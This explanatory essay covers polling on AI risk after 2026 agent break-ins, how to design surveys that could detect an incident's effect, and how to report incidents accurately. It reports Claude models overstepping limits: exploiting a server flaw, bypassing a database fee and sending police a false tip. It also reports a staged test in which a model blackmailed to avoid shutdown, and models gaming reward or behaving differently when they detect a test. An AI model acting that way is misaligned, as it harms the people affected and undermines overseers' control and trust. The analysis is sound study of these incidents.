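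Navigator found a similar pattern. The most common concern on its list was bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks (75%), followed by fake content that makes it hard to tell what is true (72%). Autonomous AI ranked lower but was still among the top concerns.

In the poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI "hacking secure computer systems", more than for any other risk. Job losses came next at 65%, then people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). The summer's break-ins could explain why hacking came first, but several other explanations fit the result about as well. The wording covers both an agent that hacks on its own initiative and a criminal who uses AI to hack. There is also no earlier reading for comparison, and people feared hacking long before AI agents existed.

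### When nobody mentions AI first

People can be very concerned about AI without considering it a top issue. In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI as a top issue, then about 2% thought it likely and listed AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters listed AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a top issue. Most of those who listed AI must have had other reasons, possibly jobs or data centres.

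The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. People who choose two issues must leave out the rest, and someone struggling to pay rent may put the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. Some may also think voting can't do much about extinction. Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compared this to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

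The break-ins could have tested that argument, but most Americans noticed no effect on their own lives, though Hugging Face's users and staff had reason to worry. By contrast, people can see data centres being built and may connect them with their electricity bills. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, with no famous accident to explain the increase.

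Repeating The Argument's question about top issues would show whether the break-ins changed how important AI is to people, but there seem to be no published results from after July. Navigator's polling provides only indirect evidence. It found that 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Many people had apparently not yet connected their worries about AI with a political choice.

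### A growing gap between the parties

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45% respectively. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Much of this gap probably opened before the break-ins. YouGov had already found in 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78%, which narrows the gap between the parties from 21 points to 11.

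Concern about AI also differed by party in the autumn polls. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. The 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity were evenly split between the two groups of voters.

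Democrats and Republicans agree more about what the government should do about AI than about how worried to be. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. About eight in ten adults overall, with similar shares in both parties, said it should be extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

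Navigator found a large shift only among Republicans, whose net view of AI was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. If the break-ins had been the main influence on opinion that autumn, both parties should have moved in roughly the same direction, unless they read different accounts of what happened. Republicans may have become worried in September, when AI companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown, and then followed President Trump's lead. He called the warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News, and held a summit with technology leaders where, Navigator reports, he argued that the companies should regulate themselves.

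The September sample may instead have happened to include unusually sceptical Republicans. Navigator also highlighted older men, whose views moved in much the same way, and researchers who look through many small groups will usually find one or two with a large swing. The political explanation is still plausible, because research on risk and values suggests that people judge a danger partly by which side seems to care about it.

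### Britain before and after

Polls from outside the United States could help to separate the effects of the break-ins from those of American politics. The most useful figures come from Britain, where concern was also high before the break-ins. In December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac found a similar share, 73%, in the United States nine months later, using a similar but not identical question.

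Britons were also worried about more ordinary harms. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the possible negative effects of AI people named most often were trouble recognising fake news and information (81%), organisations using their data without permission (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%). When the agency asked in June about the important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%).

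King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, released in May, reports that Britons widely fear what AI will do to jobs and society but are somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. People in both countries seem to see AI as more of a threat to society than to themselves, which may help explain why AI isn't a top issue despite strong concern about it.

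In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen in Britain as well. This makes it less likely that American party politics explains the whole rise. But it doesn't show that the break-ins were the cause, because Britons had heard the same warnings from company leaders. Britain also can't serve as a comparison group, because the news had reached people there too.

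### What else happened in September

It is hard to attribute the autumn poll results to the break-ins, mainly because so much else happened before the polls. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%.

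These warnings probably reached more people than the break-ins did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, while most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face breach. The comparison is imperfect because a few focus groups can't represent the country and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. The breach may also have become better known by September, when Google and OpenAI made further disclosures.

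The effects of the break-ins and the warnings are also hard to separate in principle. If the break-ins helped persuade company leaders to speak out, then the break-ins caused part of the warnings' effect. A warning about rogue agents may also be more convincing after agents have broken into something, as the Engagious groups suggested. In that case, neither would have had much effect alone, and there would be no clear way to divide the change between them.

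The timing of polls also biases their results. Pollsters tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, and at least five organisations published or conducted major AI polls in the second half of September. Such polls are likely to measure concern near its peak. If concern falls again by the winter, as Downs's cycle of public attention would predict, fewer pollsters may be asking about AI by then.

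Long series with unchanged wording would reduce this problem, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment. Even Pew's series, one of the best available, has recently produced only one figure a year, so many incidents and arguments about AI occur between readings.

Most polls also use a different sample of people each time, so they can't show who changed their mind. A steady national average could mean that nobody reacted to the break-ins, or that some people became more worried while a similar number became less so, perhaps because they had started using AI at work. Most importantly, none of these autumn polls seems to have included a question about which incidents people remembered, so there is no way to check whether the people who knew about the break-ins were the ones who became more concerned.

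### A survey that could detect an effect

To find out whether an incident changes public concern, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after it. The Annenberg survey shows that this is practical, since 1,241 of the 1,330 people in its first round (93%) took part again about four months later.

Interviewing the same people twice also measures change more precisely, because stable differences between people cancel out. Annenberg's 95% range for the change in the share who expected AI to harm the country was 9.6 points wide when it treated the two rounds as separate samples, and 7.4 points wide when it measured the change in each person's answer. Separate samples would need about two thirds more people to match that precision. With the same improvement, the Reuters/Ipsos poll's margin of error for the change would have been about 2.9 points instead of 3.8, just under the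 three-point rise.

The order of the questions would matter. Interviewers would first ask about the most important problems facing the country, before any mention of AI. They would then ask people to name something that had gone wrong with AI, and only then how worried they were. After that, they would ask about alignment risk itself, such as whether AI systems can do things their developers did not want. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's question about whether generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do" would be a good choice because a break-in by an agent is directly relevant to it.

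Questions about specific incidents would come last, so that describing the incidents could not affect the earlier answers. The list should include a made-up incident, because some people say they have heard of whatever an interviewer mentions. Researchers could also ask whether people blamed the company, the AI system or both, which would help show whether an incident had changed their view of AI as a whole.

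The analysis would then compare people who had heard of the incident with people who had not. Here is an invented example:

| | Worried before | Worried after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the incident | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Had not heard of it | 36% | 40% | +4 points |

The four-point rise among people who had not heard of the incident must have another cause, such as warnings from company leaders. If that cause affected both groups equally, the incident accounts for the remaining six points of the rise among people who had heard of it. But the other cause probably affected this group more, since people who hear about incidents follow the news more closely and so hear more of the warnings.

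Random assignment would get around this problem. The researchers could take people who had not heard of the incident, have a randomly chosen half read a short, accurate account of it, and compare the two halves immediately and again some months later. This would show how the story affects people who learn of it, though reading an account in a survey isn't quite the same as hearing about it from a friend or seeing it on the news every night for a week.

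Pollsters should also interview a random part of the panel each week, so that researchers could see whether concern rose after the incident, after the warnings, or before either. Annenberg did something similar in the summer, when it interviewed one half of its sample on June 16–28 and the other on July 7–19. If the second half had started two weeks later, one half would have been interviewed before OpenAI's disclosure and the other after it.

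People who are interviewed repeatedly may start paying more attention to AI because they know they will be asked about it again. Comparing their answers with those of a new sample asked the same questions in each round would show how large this effect was.

The best remaining way to study the summer of 2026 is probably to survey Annenberg's 1,241 respondents again, since they first answered just before the disclosure and couldn't have been influenced by it. Researchers could measure how much each person's views had changed and ask what they remembered. They could no longer separate the effects of the break-ins from those of the September warnings very well, so a convincing answer will probably require a panel that is already in place when another incident happens.

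## Telling the public about alignment risk accurately

People who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more afraid of catastrophe but were still much more concerned about present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test the common worry that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Other participants saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

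These experiments measured what individual readers worried about. Talk of catastrophe could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and research budgets, because space and money are limited in a way that worry may not be. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has argued that Anthropic's safety policy focused too much on possible future disasters and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her complaint is about a company's priorities, and an experiment with headlines can't settle that.

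Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

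This method only ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if all six move people. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what someone could say about it. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, people would have picked the theme's messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

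Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk, and mobilising people is a different goal from informing them. A message about jobs could collect many signatures without teaching anyone about alignment. It might not even lead to much action, because people in the focus groups who cared about jobs rarely connected the risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Present harms or the risk actually meant

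Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They expect campaigns on everyday concerns to create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. The rise in searches for AI regulation after Adam Raine's case is consistent with that expectation. Claims about present harms are also easier to check than predictions.

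The strategy has a drawback if the campaigner's real worry is loss of control. A law on companion chatbots for teenagers would do little to stop an agent from breaking into a server, so the public could get the rules it asked for and be no safer from loss of control. Supporters might also feel misled if they later found out that a campaign about children was meant to build support for something else.

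The break-ins of 2026 have made this choice easier because they were alignment failures that had already happened. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the first disclosure, when existential risk had no comparable example. A writer can now describe a real event, then explain separately why some researchers expect similar behaviour to be far more dangerous in more capable systems. That explanation is an argument about the future, and readers should be able to reject it while still accepting that the event happened.

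### A vivid case or a typical one

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. The case that made headlines was a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

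Two less famous cases, neither involving a murder, probably reveal more about alignment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a tool on a university's server, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Both models got around an obstacle without permission, which is close to what alignment researchers fear.

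Vivid cases are useful because people remember stories longer than statistics, and one clear example is enough to disprove the belief that AI can only do what humans tell it to. A single well-documented case supports a writer's claim that something can happen, but readers may also infer from it how common the behaviour is, which one case can't show. A writer who claims that it happens often needs a count.

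Listeners drop most of the details when they retell a story, so it helps to consider which sentence they will repeat. "An AI dodged the fee on a government database" would leave people with roughly the right idea. "An AI lied to the police about a murder" would probably be repeated more widely, but it claims more than anyone knows.

### Evidence from staged tests

Before 2026, the best-known examples of alignment failure came from laboratories. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4 was placed in a simulated company where internal emails indicated that it might be shut down. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios. The scenarios were designed to provoke such behaviour, so that figure does not measure how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.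 A commentator for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, praised Anthropic's openness about the results but knew of no case outside research.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers then were impressed by striking anecdotes and credited the apes with human abilities. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

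Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in scheming research: too many anecdotes, too little theory, and a readiness to describe models in terms of human motives. They wanted more rigorous experiments with proper controls. For example, if a model hides information after researchers tell it to pursue a goal at all costs, a control would show what it does without that instruction. They did not argue that scheming was impossible or that nobody should study it.

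Researchers have a reasonable case for building such demonstrations. Anthropic's alignment team describes its case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can measure similar failures and design safeguards. They can also repeat a test, change one condition at a time and find a problem before it hurts anyone, which they can't do with a real accident. This supports using the tests to find failures, but it doesn't justify reporting the results as if they happened in ordinary use.

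Press coverage often fails to distinguish experimental models from released products. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a study of an experimental model, but its headline refers only to "AI" that was "hiding dangerous intent" 70% of the time. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think the study was about a product they use.

Laboratory results can also be too reassuring. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the police tip. In staged scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation, and chose not to report them in full.

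Part of Summerfield's criticism doesn't apply to the break-ins of 2026, because nobody designed them to show misbehaviour. It is still unclear what the models were aiming at, but researchers can investigate this by turning a real event into an experiment. Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its break-ins to give the model stronger signs that it was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This result is more informative than the break-in alone because it suggests that the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation didn't fully explain the attack.

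### How much intent to imply

Headlines about the police tip differed mainly in how much intent they attributed to the model. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, described it as "posing as a person", while Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, used "fabricates", which usually implies deceit. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, kept to what happened and added that the tip didn't seem to have diverted police resources.

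Critics of human-like language about AI assume that it changes what readers believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 815 people in the United States. Seven hundred and eighteen of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either recommendation systems or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some read versions with human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read versions that replaced such phrases with descriptions like "the mechanisms behind them". The remaining 97 read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, so that the researchers could check whether one reading session could change opinions at all.

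Human-like wording made little or no difference. The 13 measures covered subjects such as responsibility for harm, loss of human control and AI's effect on society. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was unclear on the other.

The warnings led readers to think AI was worse for society and to have less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. For safety testing, a real change predicted the answers about 37 times better than no change. But the safety-testing questions differed before and after reading, and that difference may explain some of the shift. On loss of control, the subject closest to alignment, the result was inconclusive.

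The study is useful evidence against the idea that every use of "thinks" or "decides" misleads the public. It is much weaker evidence about incidents, because no participant read about a failure, and "how they think" is far milder than "hiding dangerous intent". Small effects could also build up over years of reading.

The most accurate description of a model's behavior sometimes refers to its goals. If a writer explains that a model was trying to finish an exercise, readers can predict that it may look for another way when something blocks it. A purely mechanical description would lose that information. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the cause of the break-ins was "not a model deciding to break out". This is right about how the models got internet access, which was through a misconfiguration, but it could leave readers thinking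 that the models had no part in what followed.

Writers can test each wording by asking what would have to be true for it to be fair, and the answers are quite different for the wordings about the police tip.

| Wording | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Sent a false tip" | Police received an untrue statement | Police records and Anthropic's logs |
| "Wrote as if it were a witness" | The text read like a person's account | The text of the tip |
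| "Lied to police" | The model was trying to make police believe it | Unclear, and Anthropic thinks it was not |

### When to publish

Anthropic announced its first three break-ins on July 30, 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) showed that the announcement had been incomplete. To publish quickly, the company had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and had missed another set in which models also had internet access. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

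Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The fuller account included one more break-in and better evidence that there weren't dozens of them.

If Anthropic had waited until September, its first announcement would have been more accurate, but other developers would have had less reason to check their own tests that summer. But false stories keep some of their influence after a correction, which many readers never see. The full explanation can also take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute reported unwanted behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later.

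A company's early account of an incident does less damage if it explains which records the company has searched and how. If another case turns up later, readers can take it as an update and have less reason to suspect a cover-up.

People directly affected by an incident have a stronger claim to early notice than the public does. Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 and ended the test that day, but didn't tell the Philadelphia police until October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In its own report, Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and explains that it was completing a technical review. It could have warned the police privately on September 28, admitted what it didn't yet know, and still finished the review before publishing.

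### How often to sound the alarm

Repeated warnings can raise awareness without changing behaviour much. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged possible problems in their conversations, such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of AI's potential harms, but their behaviour didn't necessarily change noticeably. The paper also cites research that found people pay less attention to privacy and security warnings that are repetitive or vague. News about rogue agents may work differently, since it doesn't usually call for any action from readers.

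Campaigners can lose credibility even if readers never get tired of warnings. Suppose 100 AI incidents become known in a year and ten are serious. One group warns about all 100. Another warns about nine of the ten serious incidents and, by mistake, nine of the 90 minor ones.

| | Alarms | Alarms about serious incidents | Serious incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounds the alarm | 100 | 10 (10%) | 0 |
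| Sounds the alarm selectively | 18 | 9 (50%) | 1 |

An alarm from the selective group is five times as likely to be about something serious, so people have more reason to listen to it. But if the incident the group missed was an early sign of catastrophe, raising 82 fewer alarms might not have been worth missing it. Campaigners who expect catastrophe can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than those who don't.

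Grading incidents by severity avoids some of this conflict, because a group can report minor ones without presenting them as emergencies. Anthropic did this in October, when it called the new cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. But a company has an interest in understating the severity of its own failures. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

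### Three accounts of the false police tip

An alarming account of the Philadelphia case might read:

> Late one night in July, Anthropic's AI, Claude, lied to police about a murder. It posed as a witness, invented a sighting on a real street and sent it to a police tip site. Nobody noticed for ten weeks, and Anthropic then waited nine more days to tell the police.

A dismissive one might read:

> During a routine test, a small AI model filled in a form on a public website. The message went to a spam folder, where nobody read it. No systems were harmed, and the company has ended the test.

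An accurate short account needs more room:

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a tip about a made-up sighting linked to a real unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. The message went to spam and no officer read it. Anthropic found it ten weeks later and told the police nine days after that. The company thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. There seems to be no published figure for how often the test produced messages like this. More capable Claude models have taken unauthorised actions on real systems in other tests, but the false tip is weak evidence of how often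 they do so.

Most of the alarming account is true, but the word "lied" is unsupported. The dismissive account contains nothing false but omits that the form was for evidence in a murder case. The accurate account is much longer than the other two, which is a disadvantage in a headline or a conversation. A writer with room for one sentence could use "During a test, an AI model sent police a false murder tip that nobody read."

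### What the accurate account has to include

If an account leaves out the setting, readers might imagine that the model had sought out the police. Anthropic had set it to work on randomly selected pages, and one was about a killing. But calling this "a routine test" is also misleading, because the pages were real and the company had deliberately given the model access to them.

Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, log in, open accounts, give personal data or submit "anything destructive". A false tip in a murder case could well be destructive, but the rule didn't say so explicitly, so it is unclear whether Claude disobeyed. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) describes a related test in which Claude had clearer instructions to stop before the final step of a form. On several occasions it submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation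 page. The tip still counts as a small alignment failure, because nobody at Anthropic wanted it and a sensible person would have known, without being told, not to send it.

The harm seems to have been slight. The police found no sign of a breach, and the tip never reached the centre that vets such information. The police still considered it serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Novaknown points out that a police spam filter limited the harm and that nothing on Anthropic's side caught the message. An account of the incident should include what prevented worse harm, since the next form might not have a filter.

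Small reporting errors made the case sound worse. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applied the word to the model's "rogue behavior". The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected by Anthropic's wider set of incidents, but Anthropic had written that it briefed the White House. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported the briefing correctly.

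The hardest detail to provide is how often such incidents happen. Calculating a useful rate for the police tip would require knowing how many pages with forms the model visited and how many of those forms it submitted. For better-documented incidents, the rate depends heavily on which total is used. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, even under identical conditions.

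Neither figure measures how often Claude misbehaves in general. The institute's figure is more useful for judging what the model does when it has the chance, because the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. But they had also asked the model to carry out a hacking exercise, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

The main unknown is what the model was doing when it wrote the tip. Some details fit Anthropic's explanation that it was producing example content. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The tip also asked the police to get in touch, although the model had left the contact fields empty. Someone trying to deceive the police would probably have avoided these mistakes, though a careless liar might not have. Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to "persistence",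 in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the unpaid database fee much better than the tip, where no restriction seems to have blocked the model.

The false murder tip suggests little about more capable systems, because it looks like poor judgement about what a web form is for, and a more capable model might make that mistake less often. Other failures could become more serious because a stronger model can get past more obstacles, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the university's server. The institute's 43 runs are better evidence of that danger, but they don't show what happens in everyday use. Anthropic thinks the misaligned behaviour in its own hacking tests is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A writer who wants to warn about stronger models should therefore start with those tests, even though the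 tip has more apparent signal value and makes a better story.
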